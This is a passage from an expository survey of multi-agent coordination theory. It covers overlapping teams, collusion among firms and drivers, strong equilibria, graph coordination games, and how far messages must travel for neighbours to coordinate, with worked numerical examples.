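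A partition prevents conflicting instructions, but separate teams can still spoil each other's plans. Suppose {1, 2} is a team, agent 3 decides alone, and they start at CCB. The team switches to BB to match agent 3, while agent 3 switches to C to match the team. The result is BBC, worth 0. Both sides then switch back, and they alternate between CCB and BBC for as long as they keep deciding simultaneously.

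Simultaneous decisions are safe if each part of welfare depends on only one team:

$$W(a)=\sum_T W_T(a_T).$$

Each team $T$ can then maximise its own part, and together the teams reach the best joint action. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) proves a version of this for agents that learn over time, assuming that each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action. Separate groups can then learn independently without any error from dividing up the problem. Overlapping groups may introduce an error, because each group chooses what suits its own part of the reward, while a shared agent's action affects several parts.

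Responsibility is clearer when groups don't overlap. If an agent works in only one team, its results come from that team, but if it works in several, it may be hard to tell which one helped. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) studies this problem using the example of a consulting firm that assigns staff to projects. A consultant may join several teams, and their payoff is the sum of the values of working with each team-mate. The value of working with the same person may differ between teams.

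Any two consultants get equal value from working together, so if a consultant gains by switching teams, the total payoff rises by twice that gain. Stable assignments therefore always exist, even though the consultants care only about their own payoffs. These assignments are Nash equilibria, meaning that no consultant can gain by switching alone, but a group might still do better by switching together.

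The firm doesn't know these values and has to estimate them from past projects. Suppose a consultant has always worked in both the finance and logistics teams and reports a total payoff of 0.6. Finance may have contributed 0.5 and logistics 0.1, or the other way round. The firm can't tell which team the consultant should leave by collecting more records of the same assignment.

Cohen proves that this kind of uncertainty can remain no matter how much data the firm has. If the records contain only each person's total, then in some cases every learning method leaves someone able to gain at least 0.05 by switching, on a scale where the value of working with one team-mate ranges from −1 to 1. This can happen even if the past teams include every size that one person's switch could produce.

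Learning is easier with more detailed records that give the value of each working relationship. Cohen presents the same condition on team sizes as sufficient for learning from these records. Taken literally, the condition seems too weak, because two consultants may never have been on the same team even if the teams were the right sizes. The firm should therefore also check which pairs have worked together.

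In simulations with detailed records and up to 25 agents, Cohen's method found nearly stable assignments when past assignments were random, but not when every agent except one had always made the same choice. A firm that wants to learn which overlapping teams work well should therefore vary the teams and record results for each working relationship.

### Making overlap workable

The simplest way to avoid clashes is to let only one group move at a time, as in Ferguson and colleagues' model. This is slow in a large system, where distant groups could safely move at the same time.

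Groups can also compare their possible gains. Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh describe algorithms in which each group tells its neighbours how much it would gain from its planned change, and moves only if its gain is larger than theirs. At ABC, the pair {1, 2} can gain 10 and the pair {2, 3} can gain 6, so only {1, 2} moves, and the agents reach CCC.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use Max-Sum, a method that combines the groups' preferences through messages. Suppose welfare is the sum of one reward for the pair {1, 2} and another for {2, 3}. If its partners reply as well as they can, agent 2's action A is worth 5 in the first pair and 1 in the second, while B is worth 4 and 6. A is better for the first pair, but agent 2 chooses B because its total is 10, compared with 6 for A. Max-Sum finds the best joint action if the links form a tree, as they do here, but its result is only approximate if they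 form loops.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested this on teams of up to ten agents that had to reach target positions without colliding. Every pair formed a group, so there were many loops. Their system generally reached better combinations of coverage and safety than five other methods, although one of them matched its coverage at some settings with ten agents. None of the five used separate teams, so the test doesn't show how much the overlap contributed.

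A designer can also rotate between partitions. If {1, 2} may coordinate in one round and {2, 3} in the next, no agent has two partners at once. An outcome is permanently stable only if it is stable in both rounds, and in the example with three actions, only CCC is. With 20 agents, 19 rounds of ten separate pairs let each agent pair with every other agent once. Pairs that affect each other's rewards still have to take turns within a round.

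### Signs that the choice has gone wrong

With separate teams, one warning sign is that the system settles at different levels of welfare from different starting points. For example, with the team {1, 2} and agent 3 alone, some runs end at 10 and others at 5. The designer can then let pairs of agents from different teams look for an improvement. At BBB, the pair {2, 3} would find the move to BCC, so it is worth adding as a group. With 20 agents in ten fixed pairs and three actions per agent, testing all 180 cross-team pairs takes 1,620 evaluations, which are needed only after the system has settled. Even if no pair can improve the outcome, a larger cross-team group might.

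Probine and colleagues use a related method to decide when two robots should plan together. Their algorithm collects possible plans and finds the time intervals in which each is jointly optimal. It then weighs the cost of coordinating in each interval against the average cost of the plans that would remain. In a problem with six time steps, coordinating at steps 4 and 5 was enough to rule out a plan in which the robots unnecessarily swapped places. Similarly, a team designer can look for the smallest extra group that rules out a bad outcome, without opening every team to every agent.

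If welfare falls when several teams move at once, the teams are affecting each other's results. Either the teams need to take turns, or the designer needs to regroup the agents so that those who strongly affect each other are in the same team.

With overlapping groups, a fall in welfare is also a warning. When agents share a goal, welfare can fall only if groups move simultaneously or use outdated information. Another warning sign is a shared agent that keeps switching between the same actions as different groups take control of it.

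Overlapping groups may also repeat each other's work. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016) describes this in OptAPO, an algorithm in which some agents act as mediators and solve part of the problem for their neighbours. Several mediators may solve overlapping parts, and this duplication can become a bottleneck when many agents affect each other. If their solutions conflict, the mediators bring more of the problem under central control, and if this keeps happening, the whole system may become centralised. The original version of OptAPO could also fail to find a solution because mediators' groups acted at different times and interfered with one another.

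Some overlap may be unnecessary. In the example with three actions, adding {1, 3} to the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} increases the number of evaluations per round from 18 to 27 but doesn't change the guarantee, because CCC was already the only stable outcome.

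## Allowing for groups whose goals differ from the system's

The inclusion rule and the guarantees for larger groups assume that every group tries to raise welfare. Firms and drivers usually have their own goals, and a group of them may coordinate at everyone else's expense. Larger groups coordinate better, which can make their self-interest more harmful.

### Three firms in one market

Suppose three firms sell the same product and have no costs. Firm $i$ produces $q_i$, and the price is $1-Q$, where $Q$ is total output. Welfare is the total surplus, which is the firms' profits plus the buyers' gain from paying less than the product is worth to them:

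$$W=Q-\tfrac12Q^2.$$

The highest possible surplus is 0.5, at $Q=1$ and a price of zero. If each firm maximises its own profit, each produces 1/4 in the Nash equilibrium. If firms 1 and 2 act permanently as one player, that player and firm 3 produce 1/3 each. If all three act as one, they produce 1/2 in total.

| Firms acting as one | Total output | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain | Total surplus |
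|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.0625 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | 0.667 | 0.056 (firm 3: 0.111) | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| All three | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Surplus falls as more firms act together. When firms 1 and 2 merge, they cut their combined output from 1/2 to 1/3 to raise the price, but firm 3 then expands from 1/4 to 1/3 and takes most of the benefit. Firms 1 and 2 earn less than they did separately, so they would not merge unless someone paid or ordered them to.

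The full group would form unaided, because each firm's profit would rise from 0.0625 to 0.083. Whether it lasts depends on what a firm expects the other two to do if it leaves. The leaver would earn 0.111 if they stayed together, which gives it a reason to go, but only 0.0625 if they also separated.

In a market of $n$ firms, a group of $k$ gains from merging only if $(n+1)^2>k(n-k+2)^2$. With ten firms, the group needs at least nine members, so small groups have little reason to form.

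### Why the inclusion rule fails

According to the inclusion rule, adding groups to the list can never create a new stable outcome. But the rule requires every group to be judged by the same number. A merger replaces two tests, one of each firm's profit, with a single test of their joint profit. The conditions for the best output show what changes:

- For welfare, $1-Q=0$.
- For firm 1 alone, $1-Q-q_1=0$.
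- For firms 1 and 2 as one player, $1-Q-(q_1+q_2)=0$.

The subtracted term is the revenue sellers lose on their existing sales when an extra unit lowers the price. Buyers gain exactly what sellers lose, so the term doesn't appear in the condition for welfare. A single firm considers only the loss on its own sales, while the merged pair considers the loss on both firms' sales, so the pair restricts output even more.

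Suppose instead that firms 1 and 2 remain separate but are allowed to change their outputs together. When all three firms produce 1/4, the pair's best response is to produce 3/8 in total, which raises each member's profit to 0.070 if firm 3 keeps its output unchanged. The old equilibrium is therefore no longer stable. Since it was the only outcome in which no single firm could gain by changing its output alone, no outcome is stable.

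Even when agents have separate goals, letting more groups coordinate can't make the worst stable outcome worse, as long as a stable outcome still exists. But Andelman and colleagues note that the best strong equilibrium may be worse than the best Nash equilibrium. Suppose agents 1 and 2 earn 2 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Agent 3 has no choice and earns 10 if the others both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If agents decide alone, AA and BB are both stable, with welfare of 14 and 6. If agents 1 and 2 may coordinate, only BB is stable. The price of anarchy is 6/14 in both cases, so it doesn't show that AA has become unstable.

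### Fixed groups on the roads

Much of the research on permanent groups is about traffic. *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, by Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, uses a measure called the *price of collusion*, which Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced. It is the total delay in the worst equilibrium with groups, divided by the total delay when every driver decides alone. Groups do harm if it exceeds 1. Most of this work treats each driver as a negligibly small part of the traffic, so a group can split its traffic between routes in any proportion. Each group chooses the split that minimises its members' total delay.

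Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proves that groups benefit everyone if all drivers choose among the same parallel roads and delays are convex and strictly increasing. Suppose the delay on a short road is $16x$ minutes, where $x$ is the share of drivers on it, and the delay on a long road is $16+16y$ minutes, where $y$ is the share there. Drivers who decide alone all take the short road and need 16 minutes. If half of them form a group, the group sends a quarter of its members down the long road. The short road then takes 14 minutes and the long road 18, so the group's members average 15 minutes and the other drivers need 14. If everyone joins the group, the average falls to 14 minutes, the lowest possible.

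Groups help here because they take account of delays that single drivers ignore. On road $r$, with delay $c_r$ and total traffic $x_r$, the cost of sending one more unit of traffic is

- $c_r(x_r)$ for a driver who decides alone;
- $c_r(x_r)+x_r^k\,c'_r(x_r)$ for group $k$, which has $x_r^k$ traffic on the road;
- $c_r(x_r)+x_r\,c'_r(x_r)$ for the whole system.

As a group of drivers grows, what is best for the group gets closer to what is best for the system, whereas merging firms moves what is best for them further from what is best for welfare. In both cases, outsiders do better than members. Wan proves that drivers outside every group have lower delays than the average in any group, and that larger groups have higher average delays than smaller ones. Drivers may therefore hope that others will form the group.

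Bhaskar and colleagues extend the result on total delay to *series-parallel* networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side. For delays that rise linearly, they start with groups of equal size, which earlier work had shown to be harmless, and move traffic step by step from smaller groups to larger ones until the groups reach their actual sizes. They prove that total delay never rises along the way, so equal sizes are the worst case for a given number of groups.

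| Network and delays | Can fixed groups raise total delay? |
|---|---|
| Parallel roads, convex delays | No |
| Series-parallel network, one origin and one destination, convex delays | No |
| One origin and one destination, groups of equal size | No |
| One origin and one destination, each delay proportional to the same power of traffic | No |
| Several origins and destinations, even with linear delays | Yes |

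Different origins and destinations can make groups harmful, as a small example shows. A delivery company has two vans, which can each take road A or road B. Four other drivers can only use B. A trip on A takes 2 minutes for each vehicle using that road, and a trip on B takes 1 minute for each vehicle using it. If the van drivers decide alone, both use A, which takes them 4 minutes each, because switching to B would take 5. The total for all six vehicles is 24 minutes.

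A dispatcher who minimises the vans' total delay sends one of them to B. That van now takes 5 minutes and the other takes 2, which reduces their combined time by 1 minute. But each of the four other drivers takes a minute longer, so the total for all six vehicles rises to 27 minutes. If traffic can divide like a fluid, the company sends a third of its traffic to B, and the total rises to about 25.3 minutes.

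Merely letting the van drivers coordinate would not cause this harm under Aumann's test, because the driver who switches loses a minute. But if they take turns using B, each averages 3.5 minutes instead of 4, so both gain.

The possible harm depends on how steeply delays rise with traffic. Harks (2011), in *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow*, studies the ratio of total delay at equilibrium to the lowest possible total delay. With affine delays, this ratio is at most 4/3 when drivers decide alone and at most 1.5 when they form groups, and an example with groups reaches 1.34. A designer therefore risks fairly little by allowing groups on such roads. The ratio can be much larger if delays are polynomials of higher degree, and Harks cites examples with groups in which it grows at least in proportion to the degree.

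With arbitrary convex delays, the shape of the network matters more. On parallel roads, the ratio has no upper limit if drivers decide alone, but it is at most $m$ if all traffic belongs to $m$ groups. In general networks, it has no upper limit even with two groups. Harks gives the example of navigation companies that choose routes to minimise their own customers' average travel time. Two such companies could route traffic well on parallel roads but badly in a city where their customers have different routes available.

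If a designer cannot break up a harmful group, it may be able to compensate by routing some traffic itself. Harks gives an efficient method that achieves the minimum total delay on parallel roads when a single group controls the rest of the traffic. In the example with the short and long roads, suppose a group controls half the drivers and the designer controls the rest. If the designer sends half of its drivers down the long road, the group has no reason to send anyone there. The average for all drivers is then 14 minutes, the lowest possible. But the designer's drivers average 16 minutes while the group's average 12, because only the designer's drivers take the long road.

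Agents may already control fleets before they merge. *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* proves that mergers between such agents never increase total delay if delays are affine and the network is "well-designed", a condition that series-parallel networks meet. If either condition fails, a merger can increase total delay.

Other results apply when each agent has to put its whole load on one road or machine. On parallel roads where every vehicle has the same choices, groups can raise total delay, but at most double it. Fixed groups of such agents don't always have an equilibrium without randomising. *Atomic congestion games among coalitions* (Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis, 2008) uses a potential function to prove that such an equilibrium exists on parallel links, even if the same agent puts a different load on different links.

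### Groups that move only when every member gains

Groups can do much more good when agents are stuck in an arrangement that hurts them all. Andelman and colleagues study agents who each place one job on one of $m$ machines, where a job's load may depend on the machine. Each agent aims to minimize the total load on its machine, while the system's goal is to minimize the load on the busiest machine.

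Suppose job 1 takes 1 minute on machine 1 and 100 on machine 2, while job 2 takes 100 on machine 1 and 1 on machine 2. If each job is on its slow machine, both agents wait 100 minutes. An agent who moves alone shares a machine with the other's slow job and waits 101 minutes. If they swap machines, each waits 1 minute. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the loss arbitrarily large, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit for agents who decide alone.

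If any group may move when all its members gain, a stable outcome always exists, and the price of anarchy is at most $2m-1$. For some sets of jobs, it is at least $m$. For two machines, the exact limit is 2, which we can prove as follows:

1. Let $\text{OPT}$ be the lowest possible load on the busiest machine. If both machines had loads above this, all agents would gain by moving together to the best arrangement. At least one machine therefore has a load of at most $\text{OPT}$.
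2. If some job on the busier machine would run faster on the other one, it would add at most $\text{OPT}$ there. Its owner doesn't want to move alone, so the busier machine's load is at most $\text{OPT}+\text{OPT}$.
3. If there is no such job, every job on the busier machine is already on its fastest machine. The best arrangement has to fit at least this much work on two machines, so the load is again at most $2\,\text{OPT}$.

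Step 1 relies on the group of all agents. If groups can have at most $k$ members and $k<m$, there is no limit on the loss, because $m$ jobs on $m$ machines may all have to move at once. For larger $k$, Andelman and colleagues report that the worst ratio for $n$ jobs is proportional to

$$\frac{m(n-m+1)}{k-m+1}.$$

With identical machines, group moves don't improve the worst case. Suppose two machines have two 2-hour jobs and two 1-hour jobs. If both long jobs are on one machine, the loads are 4 and 2 hours, although 3 and 3 is possible. The owners of the long jobs would like to swap one for a short job, but the owner of that short job would then wait 3 hours instead of 2. With $m$ machines, similar examples reach a ratio of $2/(1+1/m)$ between the longest load and the best possible one, which approaches 2 as $m$ grows. The ratio never exceeds 2 even if agents decide alone.

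Andelman and colleagues also study agents who build a network. Each agent's cost is $\alpha$ for every link it buys, plus the sum of its distances to all the other agents. If $\alpha\ge2$, a strong equilibrium exists and its total cost is never more than twice the minimum, whereas some Nash equilibria can cost at least three times the minimum. If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2 and there are at least six agents, no outcome is stable once groups of three may coordinate.

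For example, suppose $\alpha=1.5$ and the agents form a star, with each outer agent linked only to a central one. Three outer agents can each buy one link to form a triangle. Each pays 1.5 and is one step closer to two others, so it gains 0.5. The triangle lowers the system's total cost, but any one member can then do better for itself by dropping the link it bought, which saves 1.5 and adds only 1 to its distances. If only pairs may coordinate, the star is stable.

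Agents who share the cost of a service may also stay with an expensive one when a cheaper one is available. Suppose 20 agents use a service that costs 20, another service costs 1, and the users of each split its cost equally. Each agent pays 1 and would still pay 1 after switching alone, but two who switched together would pay 0.5 each. For such games with $n$ agents, *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* cites a worst ratio of equilibrium cost to lowest possible cost of $n$ when agents decide alone. In a strong equilibrium, where one exists, the ratio is at most $H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$, or about 3.6 for 20 agents.

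### When separate payoffs still guarantee half of the best welfare

*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* also gives a general condition under which group moves help. Welfare must be the sum of the agents' payoffs, and adding an agent must never lower it. Each agent's payoff must also be at least its *marginal contribution*, the amount welfare would fall if that agent withdrew and the others kept their actions. Every strong equilibrium then has at least half of the best possible welfare, while a Nash equilibrium can have as little as $1/n$ of it.

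The proof removes agents from the group one at a time. If all agents switched from the strong equilibrium $a$ to the best joint action $a^{\text{opt}}$, at least one would not gain. We call it agent 1 and keep it at its current action. If all the others switched, at least one of them would not gain, so we call it agent 2 and keep it at its current action too. We continue until every agent has a number.

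Let $W_i$ be welfare when agents $i,\dots,n$ have switched and the others have not. Agent $i$ gets at least its marginal contribution in that arrangement. Withdrawing agent $i$ would leave welfare no higher than $W_{i+1}$, in which agent $i$ takes part with its old action. Its payoff after the switch is therefore at least $W_i-W_{i+1}$, and its current payoff is at least as high. Adding these up for all agents cancels everything except the first and last terms:

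$$W(a)\ \ge\ W(a^{\text{opt}})-W(a).$$

So $W(a)$ is at least half of $W(a^{\text{opt}})$. This is the usual guarantee of $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ from *coalitional smoothness*, with $\lambda=\mu=1$. Unlike earlier results for agents who decide alone, this result doesn't assume diminishing returns.

The three firms don't meet the condition. When each produces 1/4, removing one firm's output would lower total surplus from 0.469 to 0.375, so the firm contributes 0.094. Its profit is only 0.0625, because buyers receive the rest. The firms can therefore gain by cutting output together, even though this lowers total surplus.

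The condition also gives a weaker guarantee when no strong equilibrium exists. Suppose groups keep forming and choosing the actions that maximise their members' total payoff, with payments between members if needed. In the long run, average welfare is at least $1/(2H_n)$ of the best possible, or about 14% for 20 agents.

### Agents who want to match their neighbours

In a *graph coordination game*, each agent picks an option, and two linked agents each receive a positive payoff if they pick the same one. Rahn and Schäfer's *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games* gives the example of friends choosing a mobile phone provider. Suppose each agent can pick either a private option that nobody else has or a shared option that everyone has. If all pick their private options, they all get 0. An agent who switches alone to the shared option still gets 0, so this is a Nash equilibrium.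 If all switch, every link produces a payoff for both its agents. The worst Nash equilibrium can therefore have zero welfare even when the best possible welfare is positive.

If any group of up to $k$ agents may move when all its members gain, every stable outcome has at least this share of the best welfare:

$$\frac{k-1}{2(n-1)}.$$

The proof again takes each group of $k$, removes an agent who would not gain, and repeats this with the remaining agents. This counts each link inside the group once, although two agents receive a payoff from it, which explains the 2. A random group of $k$ that contains a given agent includes any particular neighbour with probability $(k-1)/(n-1)$, which gives the rest of the formula. The bound also holds if agents have their own preferences among the options, or if links give payoffs for other combinations of choices, as long as no payoff is negative.

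For 20 agents, the guaranteed share is 1/38 with pairs and 9/38 (about 0.24) with groups of ten. Examples from Rahn and Schäfer show that the guaranteed share cannot exceed $(k-1)/(2n-k-1)$, or about 0.31 for groups of ten. This limit equals the earlier quick bound for agents with a shared goal when every pair shares a reward. The difference is clearest when all agents may coordinate, since a shared goal then guarantees the best outcome, while separate goals guarantee only half its value.

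In a two-agent example, agent 1 can earn 1.01 from a private option or 1 by matching agent 2, who earns 1 from a match and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 keeps its private option, so total welfare is 1.01, although matching would give 2. The pair can't agree to match unless agent 2 can compensate agent 1.

Allowing larger groups can also remove every stable outcome. Rahn and Schäfer prove that a strong equilibrium always exists if the links form a tree, but a single loop can leave no outcome that is stable against pairs. For any fixed $k\ge2$, deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete. If agents move only when their payoffs more than double, every sequence of moves ends, but the guaranteed share is half as large.

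A designer may do better by fixing some agents' actions than by letting groups coordinate. Rahn and Schäfer prove that fixing the actions of $k$ of the $n$ agents according to a good plan can guarantee $k/n$ of that plan's welfare, even if everyone else decides alone. With 20 agents, fixing ten can guarantee half of the plan's welfare, compared with at most about 0.31 of the best welfare if all groups of up to ten may coordinate. But the designer needs to know a good plan and have authority over those ten agents.

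The guarantee can be much higher if each agent has few links. *Topological Bounds on the Price of Anarchy of Clustering Games on Networks* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2023) shows that it is at least $1/(2\Delta)$ once pairs may coordinate, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of links any agent has. This assumes that agents have no preferences beyond matching and that each link benefits both of its agents equally. For 1,000 agents with at most five links each, letting pairs coordinate guarantees at least 1/10 of the best welfare, compared with 1/1,998 from the general formula. If all agents can choose from the same $c$ options, the guarantee is at least $1/c$ even when they decide alone, so permitting groups is most valuable when agents have different options.

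### Finding out who pays for a group's gain

To decide whether to permit a group, the designer can split the change in welfare into two parts:

$$\Delta W=\Delta U_{\text{members}}+\Delta U_{\text{outsiders}}.$$

A group that gains by matching its members' actions better, like the agents who swap machines, need not harm outsiders. But the three merged firms gain 0.0625 in total while buyers lose 0.156, and the delivery company saves 1 minute by delaying other drivers 4 minutes. The designer should reject a group if outsiders lose more than its members gain, unless the designer can change the group's incentives.

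The outsiders have to include people who choose no action in the model, such as the buyers in the market example. If we looked only at the three firms, their merger would seem beneficial, because it raises their total profit from 0.1875 to 0.25.

The designer also has to let outsiders respond before measuring the change. If firm 3 kept its output at 1/4, firms 1 and 2 would gain about 0.016 in total by cutting theirs. Once firm 3 responds, firms 1 and 2 lose about 0.014 in total compared with acting separately, while firm 3 gains 0.049 and buyers lose 0.059. Coordination can therefore harm both the group and the system while benefiting one outsider.

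If a group gains by harming outsiders, the designer can charge the group for the harm. A charge equal to the 4 minutes of delay that the second van causes other drivers would keep it on road A, because the company saves only 1 minute by moving it. The designer can also add some of those outsiders to the group. If the dispatcher also had to minimise the delay of two of the four drivers on road B, moving the van would save the company 1 minute but delay those drivers by 2 minutes in total, so the van would stay on A. In the market, adding more firms to the group would not have this effect, because the losses fall on buyers.

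## Deciding how far messages must travel

Agents who all want to match one another can still fail to do so if they learn too little before they act. In the earlier sections, a permitted group could choose its members' actions jointly. Here each agent chooses alone but can first exchange messages with nearby agents, so the designer has to decide how far messages should travel.

*Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) studies agents on a network who each pick one of two actions and want to match their direct neighbours. The actions could be driving on the left or the right, or using one of two names for a new object. Either action is fine as long as neighbours agree. Each agent can message everyone within $r$ links, and all agents send their messages at the same time, then choose. A radius of 3 can represent three rounds in which direct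 neighbours pass messages along.

### Measuring mismatches

The measure of failure, called *inefficiency*, is twice the share of linked pairs that choose differently:

$$I=2\times\frac{\text{linked pairs that choose differently}}{\text{all linked pairs}}.$$

It is 0 if all neighbours match, 1 on average if every agent tosses its own coin, and 2 if no neighbours match.

Inefficiency is always 0 in two equilibria, one where everyone picks the first action and one where everyone picks the second. Hutchcroft and colleagues exclude these because the agents would need to have agreed beforehand on which one to play. They look for equilibria in which swapping the names of the two actions would leave every agent's strategy unchanged. Each agent then takes each action with probability 1/2. Without messages, the only such strategy is to toss a coin, which gives an inefficiency of 1. With messages, agents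 can coordinate their choices. If the radius covers the whole network, one agent can toss a coin and tell everyone the result.

A designer who can fix a convention in advance should do so, since the agents then need no messages to agree on it. The communication radius matters when the choice comes up later, for example when robots need a common name for something none of them has encountered before.

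### Leaders and communities

Agents more than $2r$ links apart hear from nobody in common, so their choices are independent and a large network can't match perfectly. It can still do well with a *leader equilibrium*, which works as follows:

1. The agents are in separate communities, each with a leader who is within $r$ links of every member.
2. Each leader tosses a coin and sends the result privately to its own community.
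3. The leader and all the other members take that action and ignore any other messages.

Neighbours in the same community always match, and neighbours in different communities match half the time. Inefficiency is twice the share of mismatched links, so it equals the share of links between communities.

On a long ring, each agent has two neighbours, and a leader can reach $r$ agents on either side. Communities therefore have $2r+1$ members, and one link in every $2r+1$ crosses a border. Inefficiency is

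$$\frac{1}{2r+1},$$

which is 1/3 at $r=1$, with communities of three, and 1/11 at $r=5$, with communities of eleven.

No other strategy that favours neither action can do better on a ring. Two agents $2r+1$ links apart hear from nobody in common, so they choose differently half the time. When they do, at least one link between them joins two agents who differ. Each stretch of $2r+1$ links therefore averages at least half a mismatch. The share of mismatched links is then at least $1/(2(2r+1))$, and doubling it gives $1/(2r+1)$ again.

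### Networks that split well and networks that don't

On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, communities can be squares with $r+1$ agents on each side (for even $r$). Inefficiency is then $1/(r+1)$, which also approaches zero as the radius grows, but the communities are much larger than on the ring. To reach 1/11, a leader on the grid needs a radius of 10 and a community of 121 agents, compared with a community of 11 agents on the ring.

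A network that branches like a tree behaves very differently. Suppose each agent has three links and there are no short loops. A connected community of $m$ agents has only $m-1$ links inside it. These use $2(m-1)$ of its members' $3m$ link ends, so $m+2$ links lead outside. More than a third of the link ends lead outside however large the community is, and inefficiency can't fall to 1/3.

| Radius | Ring | Grid with square communities | Tree-like network, at best |
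|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.348 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.334 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.333 |

These networks differ in their *amenability*. A network is $(\varepsilon,r)$-amenable if cutting at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its links can split it into communities in which every member is within $r$ links of one particular member. By Theorem 1, every $(\varepsilon,r)$-amenable network has a leader equilibrium with inefficiency of at most $\varepsilon$. Conversely, any network with such an equilibrium is $(\varepsilon,r)$-amenable, because cutting the links between the equilibrium's communities produces the required split.

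A network is also amenable if it fits on a flat map with no links crossing, as many street networks nearly do, and the number of links per agent is capped. A large enough radius then makes $\varepsilon$ as small as the designer likes, and the radius needed doesn't depend on the number of agents. Random networks in which agents average more than one link each are not amenable in this sense, and neither are many "small-world" models of social networks, which add long-distance links to local ones.

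### Agents at the border

In a leader equilibrium, agents at the border must have a reason to follow their own leader. Suppose an agent has one neighbour in its own community and two in the next, and is close enough to hear both leaders. If it follows its own leader, it matches the first neighbour every time and each of the others half the time, for an average of 2 matches. If it knew the other leader's toss, it could follow that instead and average 2.5.

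When messages are private, the other leader sends its result only to its own community. The border agent therefore cannot match those two neighbours more than half the time, so its best option is to follow its own leader.

Some agents can only broadcast, like a householder who puts up a yard sign. Their communities then have to be *stable*, meaning each member has at least as many neighbours inside as outside. A member of a stable community gains nothing by following another leader, even if it hears that leader's toss. The ring and grid communities above are stable whenever $r$ is large enough to give them more than one member, so being limited to broadcasting does not make them worse off.

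In other networks, the designer can start from any good split and remove members who have more neighbours outside than inside, one at a time. Removing the border agent in the example takes away two cross-links and creates one. Every removal reduces the number of links leaving the community by at least one, so there can't be more removals than there were cross-links to begin with. Each removed agent spoils at most $d_{\max}$ links, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of links any agent has. Theorem 4 therefore guarantees an equilibrium with public messages and inefficiency of at most $\varepsilon d_{\max}$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and up to five links per agent, the limit on inefficiency rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

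### When nobody has drawn the communities

In the cases so far, someone has already divided the agents and appointed the leaders, which is itself central planning. Theorem 5 covers agents that must divide themselves and choose their own leaders, on networks that look the same from every agent's position.

The agents agree on a shape in advance, such as a square of a certain size, and consider every place on the network where it could go. At each place, the agents broadcast random numbers between 0 and 1, add them up and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is below a set level, they select that square. No member can influence the result by choosing its own number, because adding a fixed number to a random one leaves the decimal part just as random. The edges of all selected squares become community borders, and agents outside every selected square stand alone. In each community,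 the member with the highest value in a separate draw becomes leader.

The price is a radius of $4r$ and a weaker limit on inefficiency:

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

On a ring with $r=5$, $\varepsilon$ is 1/11, so agents need a radius of 20 and the upper limit is about 0.31. With the same radius, communities drawn in advance would achieve 1/41, about 0.024. The agents may do better than their upper limit, but a designer who can draw the borders beforehand should probably do so, even if the actions have to wait.

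### From any good strategy to a leader equilibrium

Agents could coordinate more cleverly by using all the messages they hear instead of following one agent's coin toss, but Theorem 2 limits how much this can help. If some strategy that favours neither action has inefficiency $\varepsilon$ at radius $r$, the network is $(\sqrt{8\varepsilon},r)$-amenable, so leaders could achieve an inefficiency of at most $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$. This holds even if the strategy isn't an equilibrium.

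The proof turns the given strategy into a set of communities. For example, on a ring with $r=1$, each agent could toss a coin, tell both neighbours the result and follow the majority of the three tosses it knows. Two neighbours have two tosses in common, so they choose differently only if those two disagree and their other two also disagree. This happens a quarter of the time, so inefficiency is 1/2.

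First, the proof measures how much each sender influences an agent's action, using the Shapley value, which we saw earlier as a way to divide a group's payoff among its members. Here the "payoff" of a group of senders is the share of the variation in the agent's action that their messages explain. In the example, each of the three tosses has an influence of 1/3.

Next, Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that neighbours who usually match must have similar lists of influences. Each agent then picks a leader at random, with probabilities equal to the influences on its list. The agents use shared random numbers, so those with similar lists usually pick the same leader. In the example, every agent gets a random number and picks whichever of its three senders has the lowest. Two neighbours have four senders between them, two of which they share, so they pick the same leader when a shared sender has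 the lowest of the four numbers. This happens half the time.

Cutting every link between agents with different leaders leaves communities in which every agent is within $r$ links of its leader. This cuts half the links in the example, so the leader equilibrium has an inefficiency of 1/2, the same as the majority rule. Planned communities of three would lower the inefficiency to 1/3.

In general, the conversion can lose a lot because of the square root. On the tree-like network, leaders can't get the inefficiency below 1/3, and Theorem 2 then rules out only inefficiencies below 1/72 for other strategies. It doesn't settle whether another strategy could achieve an inefficiency between 1/72 and 1/3. No one knows yet whether any network has a strategy that beats its best leader equilibrium.

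Theorem 3 generalises this result beyond two actions. Suppose each agent produces a number that depends only on independent inputs within $r$ links, and these numbers all have mean zero and the same variance. If the correlation between neighbours averages at least $1-\varepsilon$, the network is again $(\sqrt{8\varepsilon},r)$-amenable. The result therefore also covers agents with private preferences between the actions, and programs that run on each node of a network using only local information.

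### Knowing what others know

Sometimes the agents know which action would be best but not whether enough others will take it. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) models people who use a network to tell each other whether they are willing to join a collective action, such as a protest. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of participants, including that person, needed to make joining worthwhile.

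*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2003) gives an example with four willing people who each have a threshold of three and talk only to their direct neighbours. If the links form a square, each person knows of three willing people, counting themselves and two neighbours. That is enough to meet the threshold, but nobody joins, because each person also has to predict what their neighbours will do. A neighbour's decision depends partly on the person at the opposite corner, about whom the first person knows nothing.

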